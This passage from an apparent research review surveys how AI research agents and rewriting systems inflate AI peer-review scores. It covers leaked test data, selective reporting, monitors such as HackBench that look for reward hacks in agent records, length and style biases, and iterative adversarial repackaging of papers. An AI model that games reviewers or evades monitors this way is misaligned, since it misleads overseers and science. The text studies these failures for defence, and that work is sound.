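| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites higher detection figures from the 2026 version, 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the artifacts. In both versions, detection from the manuscript alone is barely better than chance.

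Part of that contrast comes from how the team built the test. The agents had not leaked test data on their own, so the team inserted leaks into the code and altered the logs to match. Luo and colleagues do not mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no sign of the leaks, and no reader could have beaten chance. This is realistic in one respect, since an agent that leaks data by accident will not mention it in the paper. The auditor also had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer, because its instructions described the failure to look for. Even with the artifacts, in the 2025 version it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the failure.

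It is easier to tell that a project has a problem than to find the problem. Li and colleagues published HackBench in October 2026 as part of *Aligning Autoresearch*. It tests whether a monitor, a language model that reads an agent's full record, can identify the offending commands. It has 169 records of machine-learning research by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one offending command.

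In 41 of the records, the hacks occurred naturally. For the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted offending commands into real records and changed the later outputs to fit. Two other models audited the insertions, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The results cover experimental shortcuts, such as training on test data and reporting the best checkpoint instead of the final one, but also other hacks, such as fabrication and tampering with the scoring program.

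Precision is the share of a monitor's flagged commands that are real hacks, and recall is the share of real hacks that it flags. F₁ combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), calculated for each record and then averaged:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
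| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Even the best monitor misses more than a quarter of the offending commands in an average record. Performance in practice could be worse, because every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. GPT-5.6 Sol also screened the records for natural hacks, so any it missed never entered the benchmark, which may inflate GPT-5.6 Sol's recall.

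Reviewers can find some errors from the code without a full record. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers that read and ran the code found errors that human reviewers had missed. One analysis treated a year of trading data as 365 days instead of about 252, and the program ran normally but computed the wrong quantity. Experts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also credited AI reviewers with finding problems in code, including a data leak. Cheaper automatic checks are less reliable. *scicode-lint* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting methodological bugs, reports 97.7% accuracy on files written for testing but 62% on code from published papers. Only 11% of the tool's model-training warnings on published code were correct.

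### From a better number to a higher review score

It is still unknown how much a shortcut raises the final review score. Luo and colleagues looked for failures in papers but did not have reviewers score the papers. BaitBench's agents wrote only short summaries of their solutions, and HackBench contains records of experiments, not reviews. The closest evidence comes from BadScientist, where exaggerated gains were successful, but those gains were invented.

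A direct test would compare the review scores of two versions of one paper. In the example with 20 seeds, one version would report 72.8% and the other the average of 70.0%, with the same method and text as similar as possible. Because the method is the same, a higher score for the first version would be the result of gaming. This comparison would still miss part of the effect, because an agent that found no improvement might drop the project instead of submitting a paper. Choosing among finished drafts by review score would add further selection.

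A similar calculation exists for exam-style science questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that models used shortcuts, such as guessing and checking, to reach between 8.2% and 44.1% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Removing those answers shows how much the shortcuts inflated each model's accuracy. A review score is harder to correct this way because it also depends on novelty, clarity and the importance of the question.

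Nobody has measured how common these shortcuts are in ordinary papers by research agents. BaitBench planted its shortcuts, and HackBench includes only records with hacks. ResearchArena's mismatch rates do not measure this because they count only papers that contradict their artifacts.

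## Padding, length and machine-written style

Padding, which adds material but no evidence, raises a paper's score if the reviewer treats length as a sign of thoroughness. Few studies test this directly on full papers. Most studies compare papers that already differ in length, and the experiments that add filler test how models judge chatbot answers.

### Longer papers and higher scores

In *MMReview*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models review 240 papers from 17 research fields. The models tended to give longer papers higher scores, whether the team measured length in tokens or pages. Human scores did not rise with length in the same way. The team published the trend only as charts, so its exact size is unclear.

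This correlation cannot show that padding works, because longer papers often contain more experiments, proofs and checks, which deserve credit. The human scores partly control for this, since people should also credit extra evidence, but people may have skipped evidence in the appendices that the models read. Gao and colleagues also favoured papers whose full text added a lot to the abstract, so extra pages in their sample may be unusually informative.

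The team did remove text in one test, where DeepSeek-V3 reviewed papers with and without their reference lists. The test measured how far the model's scores were from human scores, not whether they rose or fell. Without the references, the average error rose from 3.26 to 3.37 points when the model scored a paper directly, and fell from 3.74 to 3.70 when it reasoned step by step. Neither change is strong evidence about padding, and a reference list is not filler.

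Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, analysed ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 journal articles, based on their titles and abstracts. Longer abstracts went with higher scores in 22 of 34 fields and with lower scores in seven. Expert scores, which were averages for whole university departments, correlated positively with abstract length in three fields and negatively in 12. The correlation between abstract length and ChatGPT's scores ranged from −0.31 in clinical medicine to 0.22 in history. A simple preference for length would not change direction between fields, so other differences must matter too. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that medical journals' strict word limits and structured abstracts may explain the negative correlations there.

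### Criticism of appendices

Extra material could also lower a paper's score, because it gives a reviewer more to criticise. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, had four recent GPT and Claude models review conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew on the appendix, and 14% drew only on it. In human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, only 8.4% of weaknesses involved the appendix. For GPT-5, an older model, the share was below 30%, so the tendency seems to be new.

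The 62% may just reflect how long the appendices were. A paper with ten pages of main text and a 15-page appendix is 60% appendix, so a reviewer that gave every page equal attention would produce a similar figure. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models do roughly this, while people treat the main text as the paper and the appendix as support.

The study counted criticisms and did not examine scores, so any drop in scores is an inference. It also doesn't establish whether a long appendix adds criticisms or replaces criticisms of the main text. If it replaces them, a weak paper could benefit, because the reviewer would say less about its central claims.

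Appendix criticisms may also lower the scores of honest papers more than those of padded ones. More than half of the models' appendix criticisms concerned methodology, and many came from comparing small details in the appendix with the main text. An honest appendix full of settings and extra results contains more of these details than vague filler does. The criticisms were often valid, and a mismatch in an appendix can be a sign of fabrication. But lowering the score for each minor discrepancy would give authors a reason to disclose less.

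### Experiments that add filler

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested length directly on chatbot answers. Five models compared 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

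| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of the length score can be as high as 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answers, but the small negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so a judge can notice missing content and still reward filler.

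The last column comes from pairs of texts with the same content, one with headings, bullet points and other formatting and the other in plain prose. Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, finds almost no length bias, with values of 0.010 or less for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. It used a single rubric and a different measure of length bias, and it warns against generalising to other tasks. The results for chatbot answers therefore depend heavily on the judge and the test. They also may not apply to paper review, where a model reads dozens of pages and scores one document instead of choosing between two short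 ones.

### Preference for machine-written papers

A generated paper may also score higher because of how it is written, whatever its length. *LLM-REVal*, which first appeared in October 2025, paired 100 human-written ICLR submissions with papers that a research agent wrote from the same keywords. In the current version, three models from 2026 reviewed both sets, with an acceptance threshold of 6:

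| Reviewer | Human-written, mean score | Machine-written, mean score | Human-written, accepted | Machine-written, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The machine-written papers gained only 0.14 to 0.33 points on average, but acceptance rates rose by 9 to 24 percentage points because so many papers scored close to 6. The research agent ran no experiments. It predicted the results, and the team capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper. The reviewers therefore gave higher scores to papers with invented results, even though the improvements they claimed were no larger than those in the human papers.

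The machine-written papers were shorter, so padding does not explain the gain. They also used more varied and complex vocabulary. Their shorter length probably accounts for part of the difference in variety, because *LLM-REVal* measures variety as the proportion of distinct words and phrases, which falls as a text gets longer and repeats itself. The complexity fits Kousha and Thelwall's finding that abstracts with longer words had higher ChatGPT scores in 28 of 34 fields. Expert scores correlated significantly with word length, in either direction, in only 11 fields.

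People did not share the models' preference. The team took the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead and had two annotators compare each pair blind to authorship. The annotators preferred the human-written paper in 17 judgments (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), and called the rest ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Pairs with the largest leads are also the most likely to include lucky scores. The check suggests that the models overrated these 15 papers, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the other 85.

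Editing human papers gives a more controlled comparison because the research stays the same. When a language model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing.

Self-preference, in which a model favours text from its own family, cannot fully explain the higher scores of machine-written papers. DeepSeek models wrote the papers in *LLM-REVal*, yet GPT-5.5 gave them a larger advantage than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

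### Confident wording at the same length

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, separated style from length. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a more confident and a more cautious style, with instructions to keep the content, structure and length the same. Six models reviewed both versions:

| Reviewer | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher |
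|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |

All six favoured the confident version. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

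Most of this effect seems to come from reviewers penalizing caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions, such as "appears" or "may", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Heavy hedging can weaken a paper's claims, and an automatic check of factual consistency rated the cautious versions lowest, so some of the lost points may be a reaction to weaker claims.

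Macharla Vasu and colleagues also produced grammatical versions with features typical of either native or non-native English writing. No reviewer showed a statistically significant preference between the two.

Claude wrote all of these versions, so a general liking for machine-written prose cannot explain why reviewers preferred the confident ones. The low scores of the cautious versions also show that a machine rewrite does not always help. However, this is a weak test of machine-written style, because Claude left between 57% and 80% of the sentences unchanged.

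### Deletion, length matching and reviewers from other families

The most direct test for padding is to delete the suspected passages and have the same model review the paper again. Someone who has not seen the scores should first confirm that the passages contain no evidence and repair any references to them elsewhere in the paper. As a control, the model should also review a version that keeps the filler but omits a real experiment of about the same length. If the model responds to evidence, its score should fall for that version and stay roughly the same when only the filler is removed. If both deletions lower the score by the same amount, the score probably depends on length.

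Random variation makes this test hard to run on one paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times, and scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If σ is that standard deviation and each version gets *n* reviews, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ · √(2 / *n*)

With ten reviews per version, the error is 0.21 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.55 for Gemini, too large to detect a quarter-point effect reliably. Reviewing both versions of 500 papers once each reduces the error to about 0.03 and 0.08, if padding has a similar effect on every paper. The test is therefore better at measuring a reviewer's bias than at proving that one author padded a paper.

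When nobody can edit the papers, an experimenter can compare papers of equal length or adjust for length with a regression:

score = *a* + *b* · length + *c* · machine + error

Here *machine* is 1 for a machine-written paper and 0 for a human-written one, so *c* estimates the score gap between the two at equal length. Suppose each extra page adds 0.02 points and the machine-written papers are eight pages shorter. Adjusting for length would then raise a raw gap of 0.33 points to 0.49, because the machine-written papers had scored 0.16 points lower for being shorter.

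Chatbot evaluators make a similar correction. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a "length-controlled win rate", which adjusts how often a model beats others to remove the effect of answer length. It also cites an analysis arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If the same is true of papers, adjusting for length also removes credit for real evidence. Comparing papers with similar lengths and similar numbers and types of experiments would reduce this problem.

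Scoring the same text with models from several families can separate self-preference from a wider preference for machine-written prose. If only models from the same family as the one that wrote the paper give it higher scores, self-preference is the likely cause. If models from every family do, as in *LLM-REVal*, they may share a bias or the paper may be better, and human reviewers who don't know who wrote it are needed to tell which.

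## Rewriting a paper while its evidence stays the same

A rewrite can do more than lengthen a paper or make it sound confident. It can present an old result as the answer to a larger question, or a missing experiment as a deliberate choice. A content-fixed test measures how much such changes are worth to a reviewer, as the difference between the scores of the rewrite p′ and the original p:

Δ = S(p′) − S(p)

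If the reviewer judges the science, Δ should be no larger than the small amount of merit that better writing adds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, define that amount by reference to human experts. If V is the score that careful experts would agree on, a rewrite qualifies for their test only if

|V(p′) − V(p)| ≤ ε

where ε is the ordinary noise in human reviewing. An AI score that moves by much more than ε is responding to something the experts would disregard.

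Experimenters limit what the rewriter may change and assume that the paper's merit stays about the same. The test is misleading if the rewrite adds new content, if the score would have risen on a second reading without the rewrite, or if the same reviews are used both to choose the best version and to give its final score.

Four teams published tests of this kind in May and June 2026. Li, Zhang and colleagues, from Yarin Gal's group at Oxford, changed only the abstract. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, rewrote whole papers in one pass. Hatzel and colleagues made ten rounds of edits in *Review Arcade*, and Yang and colleagues ran the adversarial repackaging of *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*

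| Study | What the rewriter could change | Reviewer feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | The main text | One review, then one rewrite | Mean score rose by 0.45 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Wording and organisation | Ten rounds of review and editing | Score rose for 36% of papers, fell for 22% |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | The abstract | Five rounds, with six reviews of each new abstract | Score rose significantly for about 38% of papers |
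| Yang and colleagues | Everything except data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and results | Up to eight rounds, with three reviews in each | 75.1% of papers gained at least one point; mean score rose by 1.21 |

The percentages are not comparable across methods, because each team defined success differently and used different papers and reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues also used a scale from 1 to 5, while the others used 1 to 10.

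### One rewrite, or ten rounds of small edits

Baumann and colleagues gave a model a paper's source file and one AI review of it, and asked for a complete rewrite that would score higher. They did this for 60 ICLR 2026 submissions, using four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers. For all three reviewers, scores rose more often than they fell. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

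The rewrites did not strictly keep the papers' content fixed. The team read five of the papers whose scores rose by at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper now had an ablation with invented accuracy figures and another had a theorem without a proof. Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from fabrication. These five papers were chosen for their large gains, so they cannot show how common such inventions were among all 60.

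Hatzel and colleagues controlled the edits more tightly. Qwen3.6-35B acted as both reviewer and editor, and a further check by the same model rejected any edit that was not of a permitted type. They also tried looser instructions, modelled on those of Baumann and colleagues, and a version that allowed the editor to invent evidence:

| Edits over ten rounds | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
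| None (the same paper reviewed again) | 27% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Looser instructions | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

Across all papers, only the superficial edits produced a statistically significant gain by the team's standard, and it was a small one of 0.20 standard deviations. Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not help. The editor mostly added methodological detail, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted other parts of the paper or that safety training restrained the model. The papers in BadScientist avoided such contradictions because the research agent invented the whole study at once.

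*Review Arcade* also shows that an LLM reviewer can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other and still respond to superficial edits. Averaged over five prompts, Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.281 with human scores, compared with 0.264 between two humans. This may overstate Qwen's agreement with humans, because the team paired each of its scores with the closest human score for that paper. The best combination of model and prompt missed the human mean by an average of 0.65 points, hardly better than the 0.68 from always guessing 2.5.

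### Changing only the abstract

An abstract contains no evidence of its own, and in the conference papers that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, it made up about 3.5% of the text. They tried three kinds of rewrite: a paraphrase, a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and a version that overstated the contribution. In each round, a model wrote several candidates, and the one with the best average score over six reviews replaced the current abstract if it scored higher. They then had the original and final versions reviewed eight times each to get the reported scores. The process took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

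The main test used 80 rejected papers, half of them human-written ICLR submissions and half AI-generated papers from Agents4Science. For more than 60% of them, at least one of the three rewrites had a higher average score than the original. That is weak evidence, because even if rewriting had no effect, the best of three new averages would beat a single old one about three times in four, ignoring ties. The 38% figure includes only papers for which a rewrite passed a significance test at the 5% level. Three such tests per paper would produce at most 15% false successes by chance, so rewriting did raise the scores of a good share of the papers.

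When the method succeeded, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude the papers on which it failed, so they are not comparable with Yang and colleagues' figure of 1.21 points, which covers all papers.

The method worked on both human-written and AI-generated papers, but paraphrases and new abstracts succeeded more often on the human-written ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that generated papers may already be close to the style the reviewer prefers. Overstated abstracts succeeded more often on AI-generated papers that the reviewer had clearly rejected, though one group in this comparison had only about 12 cases.

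The team also tried new abstracts on 20 articles from *Nature Communications*. Scores rose significantly for four of them with Gemini and for one with GPT 5.4 Mini, and the significance test would produce one in 20 by chance. These articles were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

### Adversarial repackaging

Yang and colleagues allowed much broader changes. They divided each paper into three zones:

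| Zone | Contents | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Abstract, introduction, related work, discussion, conclusion | Any rewriting that adds no unsupported scientific claim |
| Limited | Descriptions of methods, analysis of results | Rephrasing and reorganising with the same facts |
| Fixed | Data, tables, figures, equations, proofs, numerical results | None |

The system starts with three AI reviews of the original paper. In each round, it identifies recurring criticisms, chooses types of edits that might address them, revises the paper and gets three new reviews. Another model compares these with the original reviews and grades how much the praise has increased and how much harsher the criticism has become. The system keeps a revision only if this comparison is favourable and a combined measure, based mostly on the score, is higher than that of the best version so far.

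The test set had more than 500 recent preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The team had already removed papers that AI reviewers scored very low or very high. The average score given by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.80 to 5.27, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 4.18 to 5.42, and by GPT-5-mini from 5.12 to 6.03. The rating scale may partly explain why the increases differed between models. ICLR's grades are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so moving up one grade adds two points for a paper with a 3 but one point for a paper with a 5.

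On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues compared their system with simpler methods, including their own versions of one-pass rewriting and an earlier abstract-only method:

| Method | Mean gain, Sonnet 4 | Mean gain, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 | +0.55 |
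| Adversarial repackaging | +1.53 | +1.02 |

This comparison is better than the one between the four studies because it uses the same papers and reviewers throughout. The third method achieved more than half of the full system's gain, even though it had no adversarial objective and did not adapt its strategy to the reviews. A research agent that revises its drafts after each AI review works in much the same way, so it could inflate its scores considerably even if nobody designed it to game the reviewer.

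Missing experiments limited the gains. For papers with concrete gaps, such as an evaluation on a single dataset, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so rewriting could bring such a paper close to the threshold but usually not past it.

### Reframing and polishing

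Edits that changed how a reviewer would understand the paper did better than edits to its surface. Yang and colleagues measured this by the share of rounds with each kind of edit that produced a new best version:

| Kind of edit | Rounds that produced a new best version |
|---|---|
| Repositioning the paper against related work | 49.3% |
| Expanding the discussion of existing results | 44.9% |
| Removing self-deprecating language | 40.0% |
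| Reframing the abstract | 37.4% |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | 36.8% |
| *All rounds* | *30.8%* |
| Formatting tables | 29.8% |
| Polishing local prose | 27.8% |
| Adding algorithm boxes | 26.5% |

These are associations, because each round could combine several edits and the system chose them in response to the criticisms it had received. The results for surface editing and reframing also overlap, since removing self-deprecating language, which Yang and colleagues class as surface editing, did better than two kinds of reframing.

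Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, isolated the kinds of edit by changing one feature of a paper at a time. They started from 120 ICLR 2026 submissions and had two models push each of six features in opposite directions, for instance towards bolder or more cautious claims of novelty. Five reviewers, most of them newer than those in the June study, scored the results. The gap between the two directions shows the effect of the feature itself, since both versions had gone through a rewrite:

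| Feature | Change in score, first direction | Change in score, opposite direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: bolder or more cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broader or narrower framing | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: highlighted or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
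| Technical language: more formal or plainer | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: more sophisticated or simpler | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Framing again mattered far more than prose style. The effects were much smaller than 1.21 points and varied by reviewer. The less assertive versions scored about a third of a point lower on average with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, and almost no lower with GPT-5.5.

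Rewriting a paper once for all six features raised its scores substantially when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Showing the rewriter a review before a second pass did not reliably raise scores more than a second pass without one. Yang and colleagues' system also discarded failed revisions, so its large gains may come more from this selection than from the rewriter's use of the reviews.

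### More praise, and a paper that went from 3 to 6

Yang and colleagues found it easier to increase a reviewer's praise than to reduce its criticism. Praise grew in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the score rose, the criticism had become harsher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these changes and was also one of the three reviewers, so its judgments were not fully independent.

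Criticism that persists after a rewrite is partly a good sign, because rewriting cannot supply a missing experiment and a competent reviewer should keep asking for it. But a score that combines strengths and weaknesses can still rise. An editor who read only the criticisms might judge such a paper more accurately than one who read only the score.

The study follows in detail one paper that proposed a way to measure how well a simplified map of complex data preserves the original structure, and tested it on two datasets with five methods. Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper a 3 and listed six weaknesses. After the edits, it gave the paper a 6 and raised the grades for soundness, presentation and contribution from 2 to 3 each. Three of the weaknesses no longer appeared, and the other three had become milder.

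The reviewer had complained that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The revised paper called them "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated the phrase as praise, though it still listed the narrow scope as a weakness. The reviewer had also asked for a comparison with related measures. The revised paper explained why the comparison was impractical, and the reviewer softened the objection although nobody had run the comparison. The revised paper also restated a known bound as a formal proposition, and the reviewer gave it credit for theory.

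One change is harder to call gaming. The reviewer had objected that the paper did not analyse its computational requirements, and the system added an analysis to the discussion. If the analysis was correct, it answered a fair criticism. The new proposition also seems to conflict with the rule that equations and proofs were fixed. The rise from 3 to 6 therefore probably includes a little real improvement, but no new experiment supported the higher grade for soundness.

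### New reviews and other reviewers

The headline scores of Yang and colleagues appear to come from the same reviews that selected the edits. The system kept a version partly because its three reviews had a high average, and the study describes no new reviews of the winner before reporting the gain. Some of the 1.21 points may therefore be luck, but probably not many. When one model reviewed the same paper several times, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.10 and 0.28. The best of eight averages of three reviews would then exceed the typical average by about

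1.42 × 0.28 / √3 ≈ 0.23 points

with the most variable reviewer, where 1.42 is the expected maximum of eight draws from a standard normal distribution.

Two further experiments did use new reviews. In one, Sonnet 4.5 used the NeurIPS and ICML guidelines, which have a scale from 1 to 6, to score papers that the system had optimised for ICLR's guidelines. The gains were 0.60 and 0.53 points, or 12% and 11% of the scale's range, compared with 1.20 points under ICLR's guidelines, or 13% of the range of ICLR's scale. A large share of the gain therefore remains when the final score excludes the reviews used for selection.

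The other experiment tested transfer, meaning whether edits optimised against one model also work on another:

| Optimised against | Reviewed by Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Scores rose by a mean of 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model the system had optimised against, and by 0.88 when it was a different one. The reviewer's susceptibility seems to matter as much as whether it was the model optimised against. Papers optimised against Sonnet 4.5 gained more from Sonnet 4 than from Sonnet 4.5 itself, and those optimised against GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from Sonnet 4.5. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that rewritten abstracts transferred between GPT and Gemini models. The abstracts succeeded less often with a different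 reviewer, but those that succeeded gained about as much.

### Does clearer writing deserve the higher score?

An author could argue that the rewritten papers deserve their higher scores because they are clearer. A gain that comes only from clarity is not gaming, so it matters how much of the gains clarity can explain.

Baumann and colleagues answer that automated rewrites serve the AI reviewer's preferences instead of the paper's substance, and that papers lose variety even if their clarity improves. In their experiment, the average similarity between the openings of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. A loss of variety would harm science, but it doesn't show that any one paper scored too high.

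The grades for soundness are better evidence. Among the successful rewrites in the abstract-only study, grades for soundness and contribution rose more than grades for presentation. The methods sections had not changed, so the experiments did not seem sounder because their methods were explained more clearly. The abstracts did not become more fluent, according to an automatic measure of how predictable their wording was, although this is only a rough guide to clarity.

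The science in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* is less certain to have stayed the same. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (different) to 2 (the same), experimental set-ups averaged 1.93 but main claims only 0.97, so the claims changed much more than the experiments. The audit did not record whether the new claims were more accurate or went beyond the evidence. If they were more accurate, some of the gain in scores was fair. If they went beyond the evidence, the papers became worse and the scores were even more inflated than the gain suggests.

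None of the four teams had people score both versions, as Hatzel and colleagues recommend. If H is the average score from human reviewers who see only one version and do not know whether it is the original, the inflation is

[S(p′) − S(p)] − [H(p′) − H(p)]

Such a study would need many papers because human scores are noisy. If one person's score for a paper typically varies by 1.5 points, then with 160 papers and one human review of each version, the average change in human scores would have a standard error of about 0.17 points.

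Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite studies in which an author's command of English influenced them. Asking reviewers to grade soundness separately from writing would reduce this problem.

A polishing-only control would also help. It would use the same number of rounds and reviews, but only to correct grammar and clarify sentences, leaving claims, emphasis and the treatment of limitations unchanged. If polishing raised scores as much as reframing, clarity would be a good explanation. Yang and colleagues say that ordinary polishing does not explain their effect, but they tested it only in rounds that also included other edits. The superficial edits in *Review Arcade* come closest to this control, and they had a small effect. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found a tiny gap for vocabulary and syntax in their experiment.

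Clearer writing probably explains some of the gains but not most of them. The reviewers raised their grades for the science and responded more to claims about novelty and evidence than to the quality of the prose.

### When the edits break no rule

Conferences generally forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers and can search for them, but they cannot forbid authors to rewrite an introduction or explain a limitation. Yang and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would have no well-defined target, because the same sentence about related work can be fair in one paper and exaggerated in another. A venue can act when a rewrite adds invented experiments, as happened in one of the papers Baumann and colleagues inspected, but otherwise it has to make the reviewer harder to sway.

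Before a venue counts an LLM reviewer's scores, it can test whether they change when a paper is reworded but its content stays the same. Baumann and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both recommend such a test, and say that a reviewer that fails it should not influence acceptance. The test has to include many different rewrites. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fixed set of edits covers only a small part of the ways to present a paper and can miss the wording that raises its score. Figures need testing too, since *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a benchmark in which changes to figures alone moved reviewers' scores.

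A venue could also have the model grade soundness from the methods, experiments and results before it considers the writing, as Yang and colleagues suggest. The model would then judge the evidence before reading claims about its importance. Nobody has yet tested how much this would reduce the gains, and authors could still frame the results favourably in their analysis.

Telling an LLM reviewer to be stricter is not enough to prevent gaming through rewriting. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, a strict prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make them less sensitive to rewriting. A venue that then lowered its acceptance threshold to match would be as vulnerable to rewriting as before.

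Baumann and colleagues want venues to publish the models and prompts they use so that outsiders can check them for bias, but authors could then optimise their papers against the exact reviewer that will score them. Keeping the model secret would help somewhat, though in the transfer experiment by Yang and colleagues, papers optimised against a different model from the one that scored them still kept about 60% of the gain.

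## Selecting, revising and training against a reviewer's score

Research agents and their developers can optimise papers for a review score in three ways. The weakest is selection, in which an agent writes several drafts and submits the one with the highest score. In a revision loop, the agent also uses the reviews to decide what to change, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score. Training goes further because it alters the model that writes the papers, so even its first drafts contain more of what the reviewer scores highly. All three methods can improve the science, but they can also exploit the reviewer's mistakes.

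### Picking the best of several drafts

Suppose an agent writes ten drafts whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.7²) = √0.74 ≈ 0.86

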